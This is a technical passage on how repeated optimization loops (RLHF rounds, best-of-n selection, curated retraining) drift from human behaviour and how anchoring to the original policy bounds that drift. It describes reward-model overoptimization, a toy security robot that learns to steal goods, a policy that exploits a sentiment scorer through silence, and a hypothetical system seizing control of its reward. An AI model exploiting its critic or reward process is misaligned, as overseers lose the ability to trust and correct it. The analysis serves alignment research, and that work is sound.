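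If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, a loop of best-of-2 rounds with a frozen critic and perfect distillation raises the true reward 1.00 above its starting level after seven rounds, but the gain falls to 0.95 after ten and 0.65 after sixteen. By round 25 the true reward is below where it started. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to best-of-1,000 and then confirmed it up to best-of-60,000, or about sixteen rounds, so the round-25 figure is an extrapolation.

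They also varied a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. A stronger penalty made the true reward level off earlier, but at any given divergence the true reward was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping early in their experiments, though they warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. A commenter on leogao's post about the paper found the two cases hard to compare by eye and asked whether the team had quantified the equivalence.

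*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported similar curves for methods that train on human preferences without a separate critic. With GPT-4's judgments substituted for the true reward, the reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Course slides by Lambert describe the same recurring pattern in training runs, where the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

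Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best stopping point depends on the amount of data behind the critic. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the critic learns from $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all possible answers suits any given prompt. A policy with a KL divergence of at most $D$ can then gain no more than

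$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $D$ exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a larger divergence doesn't raise this ceiling, so the permitted divergence should grow only with that logarithm. After the first few rounds, each round of best-of-2 adds about $\log 2$ nats to the divergence from the starting policy. By this rule, each extra round requires twice as many comparisons, and ten extra rounds require about a thousand times as many.

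Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained critics on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward achievable with each critic rose with the square root of $\log M$, as the theory predicts, although a curve in $\log M$ fit the smallest critic's results almost as well. They selected and reweighted answers from one fixed model and used no human judges, so these experiments don't test the rule in a real training loop.

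Fresh critics move the peak. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning formula to $k$ equal stages with a newly trained critic in each:

$$R(d)=d\,\big(\alpha-\beta\log(d/k)\big)$$

The peak is then $k$ times as far from the starting model. The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that distances add up across stages. Gao and colleagues leave both assumptions to future work. The formula also assumes the judge is correct, so a developer who follows it will stop later and do more of any harm that the judge overlooks.

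### Why a cap on rounds can fail

The critic's score rises both before and after the true score peaks, so a developer can't use it to tell when to stop. The developer has to measure the true score separately, for instance with careful human review, and an average over a sample of outputs can miss a rare disaster. It may also be best to run no rounds at all. In the storeroom example, when the developer tilts whole episodes, the true value falls in every round while the critic's score rises.

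To be useful, a cap on the number of rounds must also limit the size of each round. Greedy policy iteration usually finishes in a handful of rounds, so a cap of three might not rule anything out. By contrast, a hundred tilts of size 0.001 on scores between 0 and 1 can make a reply at most about 11% more likely than it was among people.

The count of rounds can restart with each successor model. Suppose the developer of the security robot allows only two tilts of size 0.1, after which the robot takes the goods in 9.7% of episodes. A new team trains a second robot to imitate the first, treats that behaviour as its starting point, and runs two more rounds. The second robot takes the goods in 69% of episodes, and a third, built the same way, does so in 98%, even though each team kept to its limit of two rounds.

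Mixing in the original human data slows this down less than one might expect. If half of the second robot's examples come from the guards and half from the first robot, the second robot starts with theft in 5.1% of episodes. Two rounds later, theft occurs in 53% of episodes, because the human data dilutes it only once while every tilt multiplies its odds again.

The same can happen by accident if the successor learns from published text that earlier models wrote. To prevent this, developers would have to add up the step sizes across generations, which requires knowing where the training data came from and how much selection it has already been through. A model that imitates its data perfectly inherits the effect of that selection, but its own training log doesn't record the selection.

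### Steps that shrink

A shrinking schedule needs no final round. By the bound $e^{BT}$, the loop can run forever as long as the step sizes have a finite sum and the critic's range stays limited. It isn't enough for the steps to shrink towards zero, as two familiar schedules show:

| Rounds | Total with steps of 1/k | Total with steps of 1/k² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
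| 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |
| No end | no limit | 1.64 |

With scores between 0 and 1, the second schedule never makes a reply more than $e^{1.64}$ (about 5.2) times as likely as it was among people. The limit for the first schedule grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds and reaches about 1,800 after 1,000 rounds.

In the storeroom example, suppose the developer multiplies both schedules by 0.1 and tilts whole episodes. With steps of $0.1/k$, the robot takes the goods in more than half of all episodes from round 18 and in 91% by round 83. Constant steps of 0.1 reach 91% in five rounds, so the $0.1/k$ schedule only delays the outcome. With steps of $0.1/k^2$, the share never passes 5.9%. If the developer instead tilts individual actions and re-evaluates their values every round, the share levels off at about 4.9% with steps of $0.1/k^2$, whereas constant steps would take it towards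 100%.

Even 5.9% is nearly twelve times the guards' rate, and the robot's average true value falls from 4.0 to about −1.4. A bounded loop can still do serious harm if the bound is too loose for how bad the rare action is.

Rescaling the critic's scores can easily break the condition on their range. Some developers divide each round's scores by their standard deviation to keep training signals about the same size. If one reply in 10,000 scores higher than the rest, which all score the same, this division puts it about 100 units above them, however small the original difference was. The limit on the total then has to allow for a range of about 100.

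With a frozen critic, the endless $1/k^2$ schedule converges to the same policy as a single tilt of size 1.64. The first round contributes 61% of that total, and the first ten contribute 94%. A developer who never re-evaluates the critic therefore gets the same final policy whether the tilt is applied at once or split into rounds, though pausing between rounds lets people inspect the model and stop early.

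This equivalence holds only for tilts. Choi and colleagues prove that when each step penalizes squared distance instead of KL divergence, two steps can reach policies that no single step can, even with the same critic. Re-evaluating the critic between steps also breaks the equivalence, because later steps then use the values of a policy that earlier steps have changed.

### Replacing a shrinking share

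Conservative policy iteration replaces a share of the policy in each round, and those shares can follow a schedule too. If round $k$ replaces $1/(k+1)$ of the policy, the original human policy keeps a weight of

$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{K}{K+1}=\frac{1}{K+1}$$

after $K$ rounds. That is 1% after 99 rounds, and it goes to zero. If round $k$ replaces only $1/(k+1)^2$, the weight is

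$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Big(1-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\Big)=\frac{K+2}{2(K+1)}$$

which falls towards one half and never goes below it. However long the loop runs, the final policy acts like the original people at least half of the time in any given situation.

As with fixed shares, though, the weight that stays on the human policy doesn't keep inhuman actions rare. The first round alone can raise even the rarest action's probability to 25%, so this loop has no useful bound.

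It becomes bounded if the replacements are mild as well. Suppose each round's replacement is a 0.1-quantilizer that draws from the latest policy, so it makes no action more than ten times as likely as that policy does. Replacing a share $s$ of the policy then makes any action at most $1+9s$ times as likely as before. If the share in round $k$ is $1/(k+1)^2$, these factors multiply to about 66 over all rounds. No action ever becomes more than about 66 times as likely as it was among the original people, even though the loop uses re-centring and runs forever. If a successor project restarts the schedule, however, the limit becomes about $66^2$, or more than 4,000.

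## Tying every round to the original human policy

A developer who caps the rounds or shrinks the steps has to know how much change earlier rounds have already used up. Anchoring needs no such record, because it measures each round's change from the original human policy. The developer keeps a copy of that policy, $\pi_0$, and in every round tilts it once by the current critic's scores $Q_k$:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{hQ_k(a)}}{Z_k},\qquad Z_k=\sum_b\pi_0(b)\,e^{hQ_k(b)}$$

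The previous round's policy can affect the result only through the critic. If the critic is frozen, every later round therefore produces exactly the same policy as the first, whereas tilts re-centred on the previous round's policy would add up.

With a re-evaluated critic, the policy can change from round to round, but only within a fixed range. Suppose the highest and lowest scores in any round differ by at most $B$. Since $Z_k$ is an average of the factors $e^{hQ_k}$, it lies between the smallest and the largest of them, and so

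$$\left|\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right|=\left|hQ_k(a)-\log Z_k\right|\le hB$$

When every round is tied to the original human policy, the limit on how far the policy can move from it is the same in round 1,000 as in round 1. This holds even if the critic is inaccurate or inconsistent. If each round were tied to the previous round's policy, a critic that scores at random would eventually move the policy far from human behaviour. Tying each round to the original policy prevents this because each round's random scores replace the previous round's instead of adding to them.

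Developers usually reach the tilt by training with the equivalent KL penalty. If $\pi_h$ is the anchored tilt and $D$ the KL divergence, then for any policy $\pi$

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q]-\frac1h D(\pi\|\pi_0)=\frac1h\log Z-\frac1h D(\pi\|\pi_h)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi_h$, so the tilt is the unique best policy. The penalty ties the loop to the original human policy only if that policy remains the reference in every round.

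### Where the anchored loop ends

In the storeroom example, suppose the developer re-evaluates the robot's action values each round and uses anchored tilts of size 0.1. The first round raises the chance that the robot takes the goods, once inside, from 5% to 28%. That chance then stays the same, because no move follows taking the goods and so its action value never changes. Entering has a value of 1 in the first round and 5.6 from the second round on, so the robot enters 6.9% of the time after one round and 10.6% after two. A third round changes nothing, and the robot takes the goods in 3.0% of all episodes. If episodes last at most $m$ moves, the policy settles in at most $m$ rounds, since the probability of each move settles one round after those of the moves that follow it.

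This end point is not quite the *KL-regularized optimum*, the policy with the highest total score minus total KL penalty. The value of 5.6 for entering leaves out the divergence that the robot incurs inside the storeroom. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) corrects this with a value function that subtracts the penalty in each state and all later ones. Entering is then worth only 2.8, and the robot takes the goods in 2.3% of episodes. Tilting whole episodes once gives the same 2.3%, and the two methods agree in any deterministic environment.

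The correction matters more in longer tasks. If a developer ignores later penalties and caps each word's density ratio at 1.1, a 100-word reply can become about 14,000 times as likely as it was under the human policy. Tilting the distribution over complete replies keeps the whole reply's density ratio within $e^{hB}$, regardless of length.

### Harm within the limit

With whole-episode tilts of size 0.1, anchoring keeps theft at 2.3% however many rounds are run, while the re-centred loop reaches 91% in five rounds. But the first round also lowers the true value from 4.0 to 2.3, and with anchoring it stays at 2.3 in every later round.

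The limit works like the quantilizer's, with $e^{hB}$ in place of $1/q$. Scores in the storeroom range from 0 to 20, so a step size of 0.1 multiplies any expected harm by at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. Theft by the guards causes an average loss of 0.50 per episode, so the average loss from theft by the robot can be at most 3.7, and it is actually 2.3. A developer who will accept at most twice the guards' rate of theft can use a step size of 0.035. Even then the true value falls to about 3.7, because the critic's scores are negatively correlated with the true values across what the guards do. The anchor limits how much worse this robot gets, but any positive step still makes it worse.

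As with the quantilizer, the limit is useful only for harms that people rarely cause. If people cause a harm in one of every million episodes and the developer can accept it in one of every 10,000, then $hB$ can be as large as $\log 100$, about 4.6.

### Retraining on selected outputs

Some loops arise without anyone planning them. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. Datasets such as JourneyDB collect the enlarged pictures, and later models may learn from them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when this continues for many generations of models.

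In their setup, a user sees $K$ candidates and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a reward representing the user's taste. With two candidates, one whose reward is a point higher is picked 73% of the time. The next model learns the distribution of the picks. Selection multiplies each output's probability by at most $K$, as in best-of-$n$ sampling.

As $K$ grows, this factor approaches $e^{r}$ divided by its average, which is a tilt of size 1. After $t$ rounds, the policy is tilted by $t$ from the first model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would reach the same policy with a KL penalty of weight $1/t$, so 20 rounds of users picking their favourites are equivalent to a penalty weight of 0.05. This weight depends only on the number of rounds, and nobody chooses it.

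Ferbach and colleagues also prove where the loop ends when it uses no human data. For any $K$ of at least 2, each round raises the average of $e^{r}$ by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the first model can reach. The rise can stop only when the variance is gone, so the model ends up producing nothing but top-reward outputs. If the first model gives these outputs some probability, they keep the proportions they had in that model. Users never see the reward as a number, and the developer trains by plain imitation, yet the loop maximizes it.

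The team tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They trained a generator on the 50,000 training images, then repeatedly drew 50,000 new images from it, used simulated choices to select 2,500, and retrained it on those. The rewards came from a separate image classifier that is right about 92% of the time. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes over ten rounds.

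Next they used the classifier's confidence in its top class as the reward. This reward doesn't specify a class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became more uneven with each round. When two thirds of the training data in each round were real images, the classes stayed roughly balanced, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

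### How much human data is enough

The mixed run suggests another way to tie every round to people: put original human data back into the training set each time. If selected outputs make up a share $s$ of the data and human data the rest, the next model is

$$p_{t+1}=(1-s)\,p_0+s\,p_t\,H_t$$

where $p_0$ is the human distribution and $H_t\le K$ is the effect of selection. Suppose no output is yet more than $R$ times as likely as it was among people. After another round, the ratio is at most $(1-s)+sKR$. If $s$ is below $1/K$, this recursion never passes

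$$R=\frac{1-s}{1-sK}$$

and the KL divergence from the human distribution never exceeds $\log R$. When users choose between two outputs and a third of the data is selected, nothing ever becomes more than twice as likely as it was among people. With four candidates, as on Midjourney, the guarantee requires human data to make up more than three quarters of the mix. The one-third share in the CIFAR-10 run meets the condition only if each choice is between two images.

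Above that share, the loop can depart from human behaviour almost completely. Suppose users choose between two outputs, and one kind of output, which people produce once in a million times, wins every comparison. If its current probability is $x$, it appears among the picks with probability $2x-x^2$, so the next model produces it with probability

$$x'=(1-s)\,10^{-6}+s\,(2x-x^2)$$

| Selected share | Fresh human share | Where the rare output settles |
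|---|---|---|
| One third | Two thirds | 2 in a million |
| 45% | 55% | 5.5 in a million |
| 50% | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60% | 40% | 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 75% |

With a selected share of 80%, the rare output makes up more than half of the model's outputs after 29 rounds, even though a fifth of each training set is fresh human data. While the output is rare, selection doubles its share and mixing in human data multiplies the result by 0.8, so its share grows by a factor of 1.6 each round. It would still grow if it lost some comparisons, because at this selected share any rare output grows if it wins more than 62.5% of them.

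A KL penalty towards the human policy behaves very differently. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, find the end point of the mixed loop when users choose among very many candidates. Leaving out differences between users, it is

$$\frac{p_*(x)}{p_0(x)}=\frac{1-s}{1-s\,e^{r(x)}/c}$$

where $c$ is the average of $e^{r}$ at the end point itself. The denominator can come very close to zero. If the one-in-a-million output scores just one point above everything else and 80% of the data is selected, it ends up at 68%. A single anchored tilt of size 1 would leave it at 2.7 in a million. Selection in the mixed loop always works on the latest model's outputs, so the loop is still re-centring, and the human data only dilutes what earlier rounds have built up.

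Zhao and colleagues prove that if enough human data is mixed in to keep the selected share $s$ below $1/K$, the loop converges to the same end point from any starting model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $Ks$. Errors in the reward then also have a limited effect. With pairs of candidates and a selected share of one third, an error of at most 0.1 in every score changes the chance of any event by at most five percentage points, however long the loop runs. Without human data, a tiny error can lead the loop to an end point that has no outputs in common with the correct one, for instance by reversing the order of two nearly tied answers. It is not known whether the loop always converges when $s$ is at or above $1/K$ and $K$ is finite.

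Users' preferences may change in response to what models produce. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) finds that without reference data, whichever output starts with a large enough advantage can take over permanently. A fixed reference distribution leads instead to an equilibrium between the reference and what the reward favors.

Some users may also choose badly on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick outputs on a rival's platform that its real users would dislike. When the malicious preferences oppose the real ones, their lower bound on users' average reward falls below its starting level, and they conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. The limit $R$ still applies because malicious users, too, can pick only from what the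 model has drawn. If users choose between pairs of outputs and the selected share is one third, malicious users can at most double the frequency of any output.

To use these thresholds, a developer has to know which data is really human. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies several models that train on one another's outputs as well as their own. If a developer plans for 40% selected data, but a third of the supposedly human data is selected outputs from models that behave similarly, the true selected share is 60%. When each selected output is chosen from two candidates, the probability of the one-in-a-million output then settles at 33% instead of 3 in a million.

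In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) prevent collapse without human data by selecting outputs with several reward functions. They prove that, under certain conditions, the model settles on a stable mixture of outputs that score well on different rewards. This preserves variety but doesn't keep the model close to how people respond. For example, a shop's model could divide its replies between false promises and extravagant vouchers, even though the shop's staff hardly ever reply like that.

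### When the anchor is an imitation

In practice, the anchor is usually a model fitted to a sample of human behaviour. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that the KL divergence from the expert to the imitator shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But this divergence is an average over what the expert does, so we can learn little from it about actions the expert never takes.

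The same paper's imitator for small problems gives such actions some probability because it adds one to the count of every action before calculating probabilities. In a situation that appeared in none of the demonstrations, each of ten possible actions gets a probability of 10%. A limit of ten on the density ratio then allows the improved policy to choose any one of them every time, including one that no person would ever choose.

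Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that better imitation doesn't remove the problem. They consider an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the records, there is another hypothesis that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, after which it predicts that people will pursue a given goal almost perfectly.

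The records fit the original and its twin equally well, because the event has not yet occurred. The twin gets less weight only because its program is longer. If the program needs $\Delta$ extra bits, the twin keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. After the event, a policy that pursues the goal in this way has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about $0.69\,\Delta$ nats, however long the policy is followed.

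If the extra program is 1,000 bits long, the divergence is at most about 693 nats, which is large for one reply but not for a system that acts for a long time. The distilled mathematics model whose divergence averaged 0.037 nats per token would reach the same total in about 19,000 tokens. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that are still new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe limit extremely slowly. They worry most about a system that could secure maximum reward permanently by taking control of how people set its reward. People would never do this, but the imitator still assigns it some probability in a situation nobody has met.

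Another experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the imitator and the simulated student in a conversation. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote the teacher's lines and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. A hard limit kept the second policy's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the sentiment scorer gave empty replies the neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted silence. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, it did the same thing less reliably. Another language model, comparing conversations, preferred Mixtral's own teacher to the 10-nat one 85% of the time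 and to the 20-nat one 89%.

A policy that diverges from the imitator by 10 nats can always do something the imitator does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". The total divergence allowed mattered more than the average per token. Longer conversations with the same total had a lower divergence per token, but silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20.

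The experiment supports part of the theory. The policy exploited simple behaviour to which the imitator assigned too high a probability, but this behaviour was harmless and required no planning. The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that nobody can build. For present systems, the safest conclusion is that a small divergence from a model of people doesn't guarantee a small divergence from people.

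Their remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrators that still has enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. Suppose three hypotheses fit the guards' records:

| | Reports | Enters and leaves | Enters and takes | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Second hypothesis | 92% | 8% | 0% | – |
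| Third hypothesis | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 90% | 4.9% | 0% | 5.1% |

If one of the hypotheses is correct, no action is more likely under this imitator than among the guards. A policy whose density ratio to the imitator is at most ten therefore has a ratio of at most ten to the guards, and a bound on KL divergence carries over in the same way. If the guards never take the goods, the robot never does either. The imitator's action probabilities can add up to less than one, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability. These requests become rare over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. No practical way to build such an imitator exists yet. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible.

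### When errors in the score have no limit

The bound $e^{hB}$ also requires the critic's scores to have a limited range. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what a KL penalty achieves without this condition. They treat the score as the true value plus an error. The result depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than exponentially.

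Suppose a flaw in the critic adds a million points to the score of one answer in $10^{12}$. A policy that gives this answer once in 10,000 times raises its average score by 100 points, with a KL divergence from the original human policy of about 0.0017 nats. Its other answers are no better than before. If the critic's errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, an answer at the one-in-$10^{12}$ level would gain about 7 points, and the same change in policy would raise the average score by 0.0007.

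Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores with no more true value than the model they started from. When the errors are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty can raise true value without limit. Their post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* explains that this second result also requires the errors to be independent of true value. The storeroom critic doesn't meet that condition, because its one error is in how it scores theft.

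They also measured several reward models and found tails consistent with light ones, but heavy-tailed quantities are common enough in the world that future rewards may have heavy tails too. The policy in the example wastes its optimization on a flaw and otherwise behaves as before, so this failure does serious harm only if the rare answer is itself seriously harmful. A developer can also clip the critic's scores to a fixed range, which makes $B$ finite and restores the limit on every density ratio.

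### What anchoring gives up

The limit applies equally to good and bad actions. If people answering at a glance say that 17 times 24 is 408 only 1% of the time, a density ratio of at most ten means the model gives that correct answer at most 10% of the time, whichever critic the developer uses. If people find a useful proof once in a million attempts, the anchored model finds it at most once in 100,000. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and aim for performance that is decently superhuman but no better.

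Better demonstrations recover some of the loss. If the original human policy comes from people who work out the multiplication and get it right 95% of the time, the correct answer starts with a probability of 95%. Better demonstrations don't help with discoveries that no demonstrator has made. To allow for those, a developer has to loosen the limit or move the anchor.

A poor imitator can also hold back behaviour that people would welcome. Rudner and colleagues trained networks to imitate expert control of simulated robots. Each network gave a mean action and a standard deviation $\sigma_0$ as a measure of its uncertainty. Away from the demonstrations, where it should have become less certain, $\sigma_0$ collapsed towards zero. The KL penalty contains the term

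$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean actions of the new policy and the imitator. If $\sigma_0$ falls to a tenth of its former size, this term becomes a hundred times larger. The penalty then pulls the robot towards the imitator's guesses in exactly the situations where they are worst, and training became slow and unstable. An imitator whose uncertainty grows away from the demonstrations solved the problem and led to much better performance.

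This solution weakens the anchor in unfamiliar situations, where Cohen and colleagues want it strongest. A robot learning to open a door in a simulator can safely explore such situations, but a system that might cause irreversible harm should ask for help instead, even though it will learn more slowly.

### The three methods at the same budget

Suppose a developer wants no reply to become more than ten times as likely as it was among people, and the critic's scores run from 0 to 1. All three methods can guarantee this:

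| | Limited rounds | Shrinking steps | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 23 tilts of size 0.1 | Tilts of size 1.4/k² for ever | A tilt of size 2.3 from the original policy in every round |
| Largest possible density ratio | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After someone repeats the whole schedule from the latest model | 100 | 100 | 10 if the anchor stays the same |
| What the developer must keep | A count of all past rounds | The position in the schedule | The original policy |

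With a frozen critic, all three methods lead to practically the same policy, so anchoring doesn't reduce performance at this budget. Anchoring reaches that policy in the first round and is the only one of the three that doesn't require counting rounds.

When the critic is re-evaluated, the methods differ because re-centred rounds add up the scores of successive critics, so random errors partly cancel. Suppose each critic's estimate of the difference between two replies is off by about 0.2 points, independently in each round. The errors then change the log of the replies' odds by about 0.1 over 23 tilts of size 0.1, compared with about 0.46 for one anchored tilt of size 2.3. The developer can get the same benefit from an anchored tilt by averaging the scores from all rounds and tilting the original policy by the average, which has no wider a range than the scores.

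Anchoring, like a cap on rounds, weakens when a successor project starts afresh from the improved model. The limit relative to people then rises from 10 to 100. To prevent this, the first developer has to pass on the original model, or the demonstrations it was trained on, along with the improved model.

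## What experiments show about moving and fixed reference points

We can calculate how far a loop can move from its starting point, but we need experiments to find out whether a fixed reference point reduces performance or a moving one causes damage. A clean test would compare two loops with the same critic, step size and number of rounds, one with a fixed reference point and one with a moving one, and measure true reward, distance from human behaviour, and harm. Each experiment below covers only part of this design.

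### Restarting or continuing between rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on a policy with 410 million parameters, a language model. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a simulated judge picked the better one. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter reward model whose score counted as the true reward. The team then trained a new critic, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on these choices and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

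The team compared three starting points for the policy in each new round. Each round could start from the original model, the last policy, or a weighted average of the last policy's parameters and the previous round's starting parameters. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

Restarting was the most robust method. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence from the original model passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, restarted policies kept a positive true reward even at high divergence, because the critics had learned from answers like those earlier critics had overrated. Training each critic on all the judgments collected so far worked best, though most of the gain came in the first three rounds.

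The fairest comparison is between restarted and continuing runs that sampled their judgments equally from all rounds. The restarted runs improved every round. The continuing runs exploited the critic's flaws again in the second round, and their mean true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the answers, which left later rounds little to select from. The continuing runs stopped improving after the policy had already learned to exploit the critic, so retraining the critic came too late to help.

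Averaging the parameters gave steady improvement from round to round, and the improvement was greater with the larger critic. It couldn't fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong, and it didn't fully match restarting.

These results favour returning to the original model, but they are weak evidence about anchoring with a penalty. The weight on KL divergence was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats lowered a policy's score by 0.02 points. Under the preference model used to train the critics, a 0.02-point advantage means the judge prefers an answer 50.5% of the time. This penalty corresponds to a tilt of size 10,000, which allows almost any change. The 6,000-step limit on each round restrained the policy much more than the penalty did.

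Restarting also changed both the initial parameters and the reference for the penalty. Runs from the original model were penalized for moving away from that model, while runs from an averaged policy were penalized for moving away from that policy. If training found the exact optimum of the penalized score, only the reference, of these two, would affect the result. With a weak penalty and a limited number of steps, the initial parameters also matter a great deal. To separate the two effects, a developer could continue from the latest parameters while applying a substantial penalty for distance from the original model.

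The weak penalty also matters for whether a loop with retrained critics converges. Wolf and colleagues call a critic *performatively stable* if retraining it on the outputs of the policy it produces gives the same critic again. A known theorem guarantees that retraining converges to such a critic if, among other conditions, small changes in the critic cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues note that policy optimization generally violates this condition.

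Under the tilt formula, a stronger penalty makes the policy less sensitive to each new critic, as well as keeping it closer to the original. If retraining changes the score difference between two answers by 0.001, an exact tilt of size 10,000 multiplies their odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With a penalty weight of 1, the same change moves the odds by 0.1%.

### What two smaller steps can do

Choi and colleagues studied re-centring with simulated robots. Their proof that two steps can reach an end point unavailable to any single step uses an example with only two numbers. Suppose an action has two settings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to 1 at the start, and the critic wants to minimize

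$$E(x)=\tfrac12\big(x_1^2+2x_2^2\big)$$

A step of size $h$ minimizes $E$ plus the squared distance from the current point divided by $2h$. Starting from (1, 1), it ends at

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+h},\;\frac{1}{1+2h}\right)$$

The first step of size 1 gives (1/2, 1/3), and the second gives (1/4, 1/9). A single step reaches 1/4 in the first setting only if $h = 3$, which gives 1/7 instead of 1/9 in the second, so no single step size gives both 1/4 and 1/9.

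The two methods can also move the policy different distances for the same total step size. Two steps of size 1 end 1.16 units from the start, whereas one step of size 2 ends 1.04 units away. The critic's optimum is 1.41 units away. A developer who uses this kind of penalty can't assume that equal totals move the policy equally far from its original behaviour, as they do for tilts with a frozen critic.

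In the training runs described earlier, four steps averaged 79.9 and one step averaged 41.9 when the total was between 1.5 and 10. Two further comparisons suggest that re-centring does not account for all of this difference.

The four-step method trains four policies in a chain, and only the first stays tied to the recorded actions. The first policy scored 70.4 over the same range and the last scored 79.6 in this comparison, so most of the advantage over a single step was present before any re-centring. The first policy's good score could be due to its quarter-size step or to the fact that it supplies the actions on which the critic trains. The further gain of 9.1 points from the first policy to the last varied so much between tasks that its 95% interval ran from −5.4 to 23.6.

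The second comparison held the number of policies and the step size fixed. In one version, the second, third and fourth policies each used the previous policy as the reference, and in the other they all used the first. Compared with the fixed reference, the moving reference changed the score by −0.73 points on average, with a 95% interval from −10.6 to 8.1. The effect varied widely between tasks, from a gain of 24.9 points on middling records of a hopping robot to a loss of 32.8 on expert records of a running robot.

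Two runs on the expert records suggest how a fixed reference can help. At the larger totals, both versions fell to low scores at the second policy. The version with the fixed reference then recovered, but the re-centred version kept getting worse. After a bad step, re-centring makes the bad policy the next reference.

The fixed reference in this control was the first trained policy, though, not the recorded behaviour, so the experiment compares two ways of continuing after an initial improvement. It doesn't test keeping the policy close to the original data throughout. The four-step method's final policy was typically about 1.37 times as far from the recorded actions as its first policy.

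The 38-point advantage also depends on a range of totals that the team identified after seeing the results. When they chose each method's best total on two kinds of robot and tested it on the third, four steps averaged 78.4 and one step averaged 74.8. Four steps scored 17.1 points higher than one on the hopping robot and 2.8 higher on the walking robot, but 8.9 lower on the running robot. The earlier comparisons of single-round and repeated offline learning varied similarly by task.

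### The case for updating the reference

Language model developers have a practical reason to move the reference, which is easiest to see in *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It needs no separate critic, because it treats the change in an answer's log probability from the reference, multiplied by a penalty weight $\beta$, as the answer's score. For each pair, the strength of the push towards the preferred answer is proportional to

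$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta m}}$$

where $m$ measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than the reference does, as a difference in log odds.

At the start $m=0$ and this factor is 0.5. With $\beta=0.05$, it falls to 0.05 once $m$ reaches 60 nats, so the push is a tenth as strong as at the start. A fixed reference therefore slows the model down as it moves away, but each time the developer replaces the reference with the current model, $m$ returns to zero and the factor to 0.5.

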